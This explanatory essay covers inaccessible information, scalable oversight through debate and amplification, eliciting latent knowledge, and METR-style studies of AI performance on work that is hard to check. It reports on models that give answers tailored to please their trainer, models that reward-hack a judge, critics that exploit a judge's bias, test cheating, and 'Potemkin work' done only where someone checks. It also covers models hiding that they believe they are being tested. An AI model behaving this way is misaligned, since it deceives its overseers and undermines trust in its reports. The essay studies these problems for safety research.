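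Christiano wasn't sure that the last pair belonged on the list. Developers could train a model on how its plans eventually turned out, but for a fifty-year plan this would take fifty years. Until then, long-term predictions are accessible only through a kind of transfer that Christiano called "dicey". *Introduction to inaccessible information* suggests that it might work if people extended a trusted short-term weather forecaster to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. The same physics governs both, but a model that has predicted voters correctly every week for a year has much less basis for predicting voters who haven't been born yet.

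One reader objected that correct transfer is not much use to people who can't tell it from incorrect transfer, because they would have to distrust all such answers, including the true ones. The reader added that if many people relied on transfer anyway, those whose values happened to transfer well would gain an advantage.

### Recognizing a good plan

Christiano used this distinction to restate the strategy-stealing question. For any plan A that an AI could use to bring about an arbitrary outcome, is there a plan A* that would get people what they want in the long run without putting them at a disadvantage in the short run? Even if A* exists, people have to recognize it before they can use it. In Hex, the first player knows that a winning strategy exists but may be unable to find it. People with a capable AI might likewise have A* among a thousand proposals and be unable to pick it out. They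 would be at a disadvantage if "A leads to paperclips" was accessible and "A* leads to human flourishing" was not.

Christiano thought this would become dangerous under three conditions:

1. People care about inaccessible facts.
2. Anyone who ignores inaccessible facts falls behind competitors who use them.
3. Some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, for example because they pursue a long-term goal that is accessible.

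He expected the first condition to hold because people want others to be happy, not just to smile on camera. They care about what happens inside people's heads, and about places and times too distant to observe. They also want their moral conclusions to be right, which is harder to verify than whether they believe them. If most of what happens in the world is hard to observe, somebody will probably find ways to manipulate the parts that are easy to observe.

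To illustrate the second condition, Christiano imagined a company run entirely on A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different customers and keeps the version that scores better on some quick measure. A company that made every decision this way would use up whatever it didn't measure. Its programmers would become unable to maintain its code, its research would stop, and it would lose its customers' goodwill, struggle to hire people, and have trouble with regulators.

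A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the handicap could be. Suppose a company has a thousand possible plans. Each affects profit, which the company measures, and things like goodwill, which it doesn't. Both effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are unrelated, the most profitable plan will be worth about 3.2 in total, all of it profit. A rival that can see both effects can pick a plan worth about 4.6. But profitable plans may mostly work by using up goodwill. If the correlation between the two effects is −0.8, the company's most profitable plan is worth only about 0.6, and the rival can find one worth about 2.0, roughly three times as much.

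The third condition requires a long-term goal that developers can train an AI to pursue. Christiano's example is total reward over the next 50 years. Developers can check an AI's predictions of its reward over the next 50 minutes, and its ability to predict reward might transfer to a 50-year period. An AI might also generalize from its short-term training to longer periods in a way nobody intended. Human flourishing requires one particular quantity to be accessible, but, as Christiano put it, "danger just requires anything to be accessible."

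If this is right, AI helps more with goals whose progress can be checked, and some of those are very long-term. A family that wants to own as much land as possible in 2075 can measure its progress in the land registry every year, so it might get better help from AI than a couple who want to be happier together by Christmas. The competitors to worry about may therefore have longer-term goals than the people they outcompete.

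Rohin Shah drew a more hopeful conclusion in a summary of the essay. Shah often thought about alignment as approximating what a human would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works over much longer periods than anyone has tested, which is a kind of transfer. If human reasoning transfers in this way, AI reasoning probably does too, and the main danger is that an AI will apply it to a goal people don't share, which is again a problem of intent alignment. But Shah's argument holds only if AI reasons about what people value as reliably as it reasons about other things, which is the point in dispute.

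### Judging next year's position

A natural reply is that people don't have to judge the distant future directly. Good chess players evaluate a position without playing the game to the end, and people could likewise ask their AI each year which plan would leave them in a good position the next year. They would prefer plans that left them safe and informed, with flexible influence.

Christiano had this approach in mind from the start, but he doubted that it avoids the problem. How good a position is depends on which technologies will prove valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating you, and all of these may be inaccessible. Even a bank balance may be inaccessible, because you can directly check only what the statement shows, but you care about who controls the account and what would happen if you tried to spend the money. An action that brings a visible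 gain might also do harm you can't see, such as leaking important information or alienating an ally. Competitors could try to lure you into such trades by hiding the harm.

Christiano had earlier relied on the user's preferences-on-reflection to value every resource correctly. Wei Dai asked whether those preferences might themselves be inaccessible. Christiano agreed that they might be, and counted this as part of the alignment problem. In his view, if unaligned AI can recognize that a resource is valuable and aligned AI can't, or can't connect it to what its users want, developers have failed to build aligned AI that can compete.

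Another reader proposed judging a position by how well you could achieve a wide range of goals from it, including goals you don't have. If you could easily paint houses blue, you can probably also pursue what you really care about. The reader thought this measure was easier to access than a person's true values, though it still depends on what someone could have achieved if they had tried, which nobody observes. Christiano agreed that access to such a measure would be progress, but thought it would leave out some important things, such as whether people were safe and could think clearly about what they wanted.

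Annual reviews help with some hidden damage. A company that has neglected its code for a year will probably notice that every change takes longer, and can then correct its measure of success. Reviews help much less with damage that takes decades to appear. The chess comparison is also a little misleading, because a chess program learns to evaluate positions from huge numbers of finished games, and there is no comparable collection of civilizations whose final outcomes are known.

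### Answers that satisfy the trainer

If a model knows something that people can't check, the obvious step is to ask it. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) explains what could go wrong. Imagine a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Developers train a model on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and it learns to predict their positions accurately. They would also like it to explain why the planets move as they do, but they don't know the laws of gravity and so can't mark its explanations against the truth. They can reward it for short explanations that seem plausible, but this trains it to be plausible. (A commenter doubted that the model would contain Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers could predict the sky without them.)

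Christiano compared two policies that such training might produce. One translates what the model knows into words. The other treats every question as roughly "What answer will make the person training me happiest?" When the trainer can check an answer, both policies give the true one, so checking can't distinguish them. When the trainer can't check, the second policy does at least as well, provided the model understands its trainer well enough. The problem therefore gets worse as models get better at predicting what pleases people. The second policy may also be easier for training to find, because it can use abilities the model already has, whereas honest reporting needs an additional mechanism for translation.

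A false explanation sometimes sounds better than the true one. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The real reason is that Bob refuses it every third day, but a trainer might prefer to hear that he refuses it on cold days and today is cold. Each time the trainer rewards the explanation that sounds better, the model becomes less likely to give the true one.

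An AI can do this without a hostile motive. It might also use concepts its users don't have. In another of that essay's examples, Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, but the AI answers only that she is sick, because that is what a human who saw the same symptoms would say. Christiano thinks losing this kind of information may be tolerable if people can still learn what will happen to them. They may not need to understand nanobots if the AI tells them how ill Alice will become.

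Flint concluded that the argument counts against building things by searching for whatever passes a test. In machine learning, developers define a large space of possible programs, set up a test, and search for a program that scores well. Flint compared this to a chopstick factory in which one department makes chopsticks of every shape and another returns only a score. People usually build aeroplanes and microwaves by working out in advance why the design will work. Flint thought developers should do more of this with AI, because they need to look inside a model and understand the procedure it follows to know whether it is honest.

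Christiano agreed that design has worked well elsewhere, but said search was badly outperforming it in AI. He hoped AI systems might eventually do the designing, but in the meantime he preferred to prepare for search remaining dominant. Another commenter, who worked on a design with a handwritten, readable learning procedure, reported that inaccessible information was still a hard problem there. Even if you understand every part of a system on the first day, it may become much harder to understand after it has read a few books. Design therefore seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

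### Progress on questions that are easy to check

Wei Dai had raised a related worry in 2018, about what kinds of intellectual progress aligned AI would speed up. He framed it using the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels of difficulty. The bottom level contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, such as alphabetizing a list of names. The next level includes problems whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as an enormous sudoku. Higher levels include problems of deciding whether some move would work against every possible reply. Even if someone tells you the move, you still have to consider all the replies. Each further level adds another round of moves and replies. Theorists believe that the levels differ in difficulty, but nobody has proved it.

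Wei Dai suggested that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up work that resembles the lower levels. This would be bad if the most valuable progress, such as in philosophy, resembled the higher levels or lay outside the hierarchy. It would also be bad if people didn't know how to turn philosophical questions into ones with checkable answers.

In the discussion, Wei Dai gave an example of a question whose answer is hard to check. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help if you save the game first but never plan to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Leaving every game running isn't a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do a lot of good. An AI could give persuasive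 answers to all these questions, but you couldn't test by experiment whether they were right.

The 2018 post raises a question that readers were likely to ask: "differentially accelerate relative to what?" Wei Dai's baseline was a world without AI. Aligned AI could shift progress in a bad direction compared with that world and still be much better than unaligned AI. Wei Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an aligned AI that is brilliant at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons, but if several countries have copies of the AI, the weapons will probably arrive sooner.

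A reader suggested that users could have the AI acquire whatever abilities it lacked. Wei Dai had no complete answer, but he suggested first building AI that was especially good at reaching agreements with other AI systems, so that they could agree not to develop the weapons. He wondered, though, whether each user could override such an agreement. If nothing else worked, the only remedy might be to stop developing AI. Christiano also thought it could be a "huge win" to make AI better at helping people work out what they really want.

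The polynomial hierarchy is only an analogy here, since nobody has shown where philosophy would fit in it. The argument gives people who can still influence the pace of development a reason to make AI less lopsided before they make it more powerful, but it gives no reason to prefer unaligned AI.

### Dividing a question into parts

Amplification and debate are both meant to break a question that is too hard for anyone to check into smaller, checkable ones. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question among AI assistants and combines their answers. To judge the design of a waste repository, for example, the person might ask how fast copper corrodes in the local water and how often the region has earthquakes. Developers then train a new AI to reach the combined answer directly. This AI serves as the assistant in the next round, in which people can take on harder questions. After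 enough rounds, the AI might judge designs that no single person could evaluate.

Christiano, who developed amplification, still considered it "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up" in 2020. But he didn't think it very plausible that either amplification or debate would be enough on its own. Some knowledge is like an experienced programmer's feeling that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. The feeling comes from years of practice, and the programmer can say little to defend it except that it is usually right. If an AI has similar intuitions about which societies flourish, a team that works through explicit subquestions may never produce them. A reviewer of Christiano's essay added that amplification has a second disadvantage. An AI that wants paperclips can reason directly about how to get them, whereas an AI that imitates people has to reason about what people would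 come up with if they thought about their goals.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes between AI advisers. The advisers work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This raised the judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by 27.5% in the best conditions. The method is promising for a dispute about corrosion. Two advisers who disagree about whether a constitution will still serve people well in a century may also find the point on which they differ, but that point could easily be another prediction that nobody can test.

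### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Many flaws are hard to find but easy to see once someone points them out, so a judge with a good critic may be able to supervise an AI that knows far more than the judge does.

In theory, debate largely answers Wei Dai. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only small steps can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the small steps, and perfect play could require an infeasible amount of computation. Theorists have since tried to reduce the computation that honest debate requires, and to deal with debaters who hide a flaw in an argument too long for their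 opponent to find it. The result also doesn't help with questions that nobody can break into small, checkable steps.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in five experiments with 507 people in total, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

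| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. This matters because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, most people who rely on AI today are deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But 57.6% is not very impressive, since a coin toss would be right half the time. About half of the improvement, the rise from 41.3% to 50%, could have come from debate making judges less sure of their mistakes without helping them see who was right. Some judges also answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose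 from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

Among AI judges, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and seemed to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, those initially in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

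Debate can also supply the reward in training. Judges are most vulnerable there, because a model trained against the same judge for long enough may learn what that judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained first wrote a criticism of the solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

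In the ordinary version, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it was learning to fool the judge. Under debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up much better as training continued. A model trained on the real answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably more valuable than the extra two percentage points. Developers who can't measure accuracy also can't tell when it has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

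The critic could also fool the judge. In early experiments, the judge was biased towards length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They found that an extra round of debate could compensate for a weaker judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), researchers compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025 and found that, for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervised, debate had the highest success rate. But the success rate of all four games fell as the system became stronger.

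These experiments use questions with known answers so that the researchers can calculate accuracy. To conclude that debate would also help with a fifty-year plan, you have to assume that its success transfers from mathematics and scientific facts to questions nobody can check. Debate is most likely to help with plans that have definite flaws. If a repository design relies on a seal that dissolves in salt water, a critic can point to the chemistry today. If the critic finds no flaw, the plan may still have one, because a critic who is good at mathematics may know very little about what makes a society go wrong.

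### Getting a model to report what it knows

Neither method directly uses information that a model has but has no incentive to report. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which grew partly out of Christiano's 2020 essay, tries to train a model to report it. One approach starts with cases where the trainer knows the truth and the model has to infer it. A reader of the essay suggested inventing the hidden facts first, generating observations from them, and training a second model to recover the facts from the first model's internal state. After enough varied examples, the second model might also report hidden facts that nobody had invented. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced introspection adapters, a related technique that trains a language model to report behaviours it picked up during earlier training. Researchers who chose that earlier training know what the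 model should report.

This approach still depends on transfer from the known cases to the unknown ones. A model could learn to report truthfully whenever its trainers might know the answer and to say something pleasing otherwise. Christiano mentioned a few ways to make honesty the easier policy. Working out the truth and then deciding what to say may take more computation than reporting the truth, so developers might favour models that use less computation. But one commenter pointed out that an honest model also has a lot to decide, such as which truths are relevant and how precise to be. Christiano also imagined asking two models that couldn't communicate to agree on a story, hoping the truth would be the easiest one to agree on, but he didn't expect that particular scheme to work.

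Developers can also try to read a model's internal state without asking the model for its own account. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating these numbers into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so a description that leaves out something important should score badly.

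This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle use words in ways that mislead a human reader. But the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed them with other techniques. In a separate test, AI investigators tried to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Investigators that used the descriptions did better than those that didn't, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

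Flint had hoped for more than this, because he wanted developers to understand the procedure a model follows. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full account of how neural networks function. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was notable misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, which investigators needed to explain by finding out what had driven a model's decisions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

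The need for tools that read activations is also growing. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning models write before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The tools are improving too. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a tool that more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as an early result.

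When judging a slow plan, it would be most useful to discover that an AI recommends the plan but internally represents it as likely to fail. Tools that can detect when an AI represents its situation as a test without saying so might one day detect this too, but they can't extract information the AI doesn't have. A model trained on every published study of copper corrosion may contain a better estimate of a repository's lifetime than any engineer could give, and that estimate would be worth extracting. But if the model has no better information than anyone else about what people will value in three hundred years, even a perfect reading of its activations would show only that its prediction was a guess.

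## How current AI performs on work that is hard to check

An AI that could only guess what people will value in three hundred years might still solve problems that have defeated experts for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for about 25 years and was the basis for many other results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies a long list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home". According to the hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of guests, even with the best possible method. The refutation came with a proof that the program Lean had checked step by step, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

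So a problem can be very hard, and occupy people for a very long time, and still be within reach of current AI. But a computer can't check most of what people want from the future the way it can check a proof. Long tasks are often hard to check as well, so to find out whether AI is weaker without such a check, researchers have to separate the length of a task from how easy it is to check.

### How long a task AI can complete

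METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes. On software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

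In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. These estimates are rough because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) gave a range of about two to twenty hours for Opus 4.5.

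None of this shows how AI does on work that is hard to check, because a program scored every task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, partly because they are scored automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours without knowing the background.

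METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published test scores to estimate time horizons for other kinds of work. The best models of the time had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a few minutes at most, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling in about 20 months. Accuracy on questions about videos depended only weakly on the video's length, with Gemini 1.5 Pro answering 81.7% correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

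AI is worse at using a computer than at programming, and ease of checking can't explain the gap, since both kinds of test are easy to score. AI can be much worse at a short, easily checked task than at a long one. In one of the computer-use tests, 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. METR points out that almost every benchmark is easy to score, which also makes it easy for developers to train AI to do better on it. METR expects real work to be harder than the tests in every field it examined.

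### The same code, judged twice

A more direct comparison judges the same work in two ways. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and found that the projects could not have used the code from any of them without substantial extra work.

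They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair each one. For the four that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original task had taken. The reviewers found these problems:

| Problem | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
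| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Four passing attempts are too few to reliably estimate how often test results mislead. Some of the neglected requirements were also not hard to check. A program can quickly detect formatting errors, for example, but the maintainers' tests didn't cover them. The results show only that the model did better on what the tests measured than on what they left out, not that it does badly on work nobody can check.

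A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Most of the AI changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as full marks, and a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

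The maintainers often objected to the code's style, but some changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models couldn't do better, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are much better programmers. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought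 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Choosing experiments and questions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is an attempt to measure one part of research judgement, namely how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems of the kind AI researchers work on, such as selecting data to train a language model. In every run, the model under test decided what to try, and the same second AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem.

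Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it could achieve in about 17 hours of computing what took them 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and even the low end is above the experts' efficiency. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

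This is good evidence that AI can exercise judgement when it gets a clear score after each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the problems easy to check, and scoring typically took under ten minutes. They also chose the problems themselves, so the study doesn't measure whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and it found none with a newly invented component. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so this is not a clear weakness compared with people.

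Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the model on four of the problems without the clear score. They told it that they would score its final work, but not how, and gave it no scores along the way.

| Model | Efficiency with scores shown | Efficiency with scores hidden | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |

An efficiency of 1 matches the best expert. When scores were hidden, both models' efficiency fell by at least half, but with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never worked with hidden scores, so their efficiency might have fallen just as much if they had. In almost every run, the models tried to compensate by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often based them on public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its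 tests often predicted the real score poorly.

AI seems to be worse at choosing research questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI's work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A study design has recognizable faults, such as comparing groups that differ in ways other than the one being studied. It is much harder to say in advance what makes a question worth a year of work.

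*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for random guessing. Its agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

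A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the time or resources to form a considered opinion. *TASTE* also rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

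In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and others that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Wei Dai worried about this kind of work in 2018, arguing that AI might speed up science more than philosophy.

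Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised. Earlier that month, he had argued with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there was a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

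### Why AI might do worse

One explanation, from Christiano, is that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, favours whatever gives a measurable result. It has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. A model can practise on a million programming problems that come with tests, but not on a million choices of research question if each takes three years to turn out well or badly. A shortage of training text is a less convincing explanation, at least for social science, since every published study contains a question as well as a design. But journals rarely print the questions that researchers considered and dropped, so a model may see few examples of bad ones.

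Disagreement among graders explains some of the low scores, but probably not the whole difference between AI and people. If maintainers would accept only 68% of the human changes their projects had already accepted, even a perfect programmer might not score 100%. *TASTE* reports a human level for this reason. METR adjusted for the same problem and still found a large gap.

An AI might also do poor work because it cares about the score. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes AI systems motivated mainly by doing well in training and tests. Such a system tries hard only where someone might check. Its other work would be what the essay calls "Potemkin work", which looks impressive but has little substance. The author expects this to harm research on AI safety more than research on making AI more capable, because experiments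 and benchmarks quickly expose bad capabilities work. An AI company could then get very fast progress in capabilities from its AI, along with safety plans that only look sound.

The essay's evidence is that current AI systems often cheat to score well. They write code that recognizes the test cases, train on data reserved for testing, or play down problems in their work. In *TasteVal*, too, the most common violation was training on data that the rules had set aside. However, an automated audit found no cheating in the final solutions of the newest leading models, perhaps because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the instructions and designed the problems to discourage it. This evidence shows that models sometimes cheat to raise their scores, but not that pursuing a score also explains their poor work on tasks without one. The essay's author calls the analysis speculative.

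Redwood Research's essay offers two other explanations. A model might sincerely try but lack useful methods because training never gave it feedback, or it might not try very hard at anything difficult to check. The *TasteVal* experiment with hidden scores fits a lack of feedback better than a lack of motivation. The models knew they would be scored, so even one that cared only about scores had reason to work hard. They also built their own tests. They probably did worse because they had less information about what would count as success.

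Researchers could test these explanations by giving a model the same open-ended task with and without a warning that a careful expert will read its work, then asking judges who don't know which is which to compare the results. If the model is holding back, it should improve as soon as it believes the warning, with little or no extra training. According to the essay, score-seeking systems should respond this quickly. If the model lacks the skill, the warning should make little difference.

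The two faults also need different remedies. An AI that works properly only when someone is checking is not intent-aligned and needs different motives. Better motives would not help an AI that already tries equally hard at everything but has had more practice at measurable work.

Human bottlenecks can produce a similar pattern even if the AI's work is good. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have been poor or unnecessary, but a team that writes nearly three times as much code also has to review it, agree on what to release and find people who want it. If those steps go no faster than before, releases can't triple. Even an AI that judged software as well as it wrote it would have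 little effect on releases if the company still required human approval at the old pace.

### Whether the gap is closing

AI is improving at some work that is harder to check. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, efficiency in *TasteVal* rose about eightfold with the scores shown and about ninefold with them hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that the rate of progress differs between the two conditions. If hiding the scores halves a model's efficiency, and efficiency doubles every three months, then hiding them sets the model back by only about three months. This calculation relies on very little data, and the tasks still made it fairly clear what the models should produce.

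In METR's 2026 study of code, maintainers' scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from automatic tests. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to about four points, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time. The difference held for only two of the three software projects.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right about a growing chasm even if AI is improving equally fast on both sides of it. Suppose a model can complete 100-minute tasks of one kind and 2-minute tasks of another, and both lengths double every four months. A year later, it can complete 800-minute tasks of the first kind and 16-minute tasks of the second. The difference has grown from about an hour and a half to 13 hours, but the model is still about two years behind on the second kind.

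Progress on work that is hard to check may depend on whether AI can score it. METR suggests that if AI judges can give useful feedback on messy or subjective work, the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. Debate experiments at Google DeepMind gave some reason for hope, because a weaker AI judge trained a stronger model quite well when a critic helped the judge, but the tasks were mathematics problems with definite answers. If AI judges share the weakness that *TASTE* measured, a model trained on their verdicts could learn to produce proposals that appeal more to AI judges than to experts.

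### Outcomes years away

Forecasting is one skill researchers could use to measure how AI's performance changes as it predicts further ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn tested very short-range forecasting by giving various models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from their own study, along with earlier results from the same run, and asking them to predict each experiment's score. The baseline was a simple forecast that repeats the previous score, and the upper limit was the best accuracy possible given random variation between runs. The best models were about halfway between the two. If progress continues at the same rate, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. But these experiments finish within hours, and forecasting them well shows knowledge of AI training, not of politics or family life.

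Nobody can yet score an AI's forecasts over decades. GPT-4, the oldest model in *TasteVal*, came out in 2023, so even its forecasts have had less than four years to come true. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it about the decades that followed, but they would have much less text to train it on and would have to keep out anything written later. The test would also cover only one stretch of history, in which a few large surprises could make a careful forecaster score badly.

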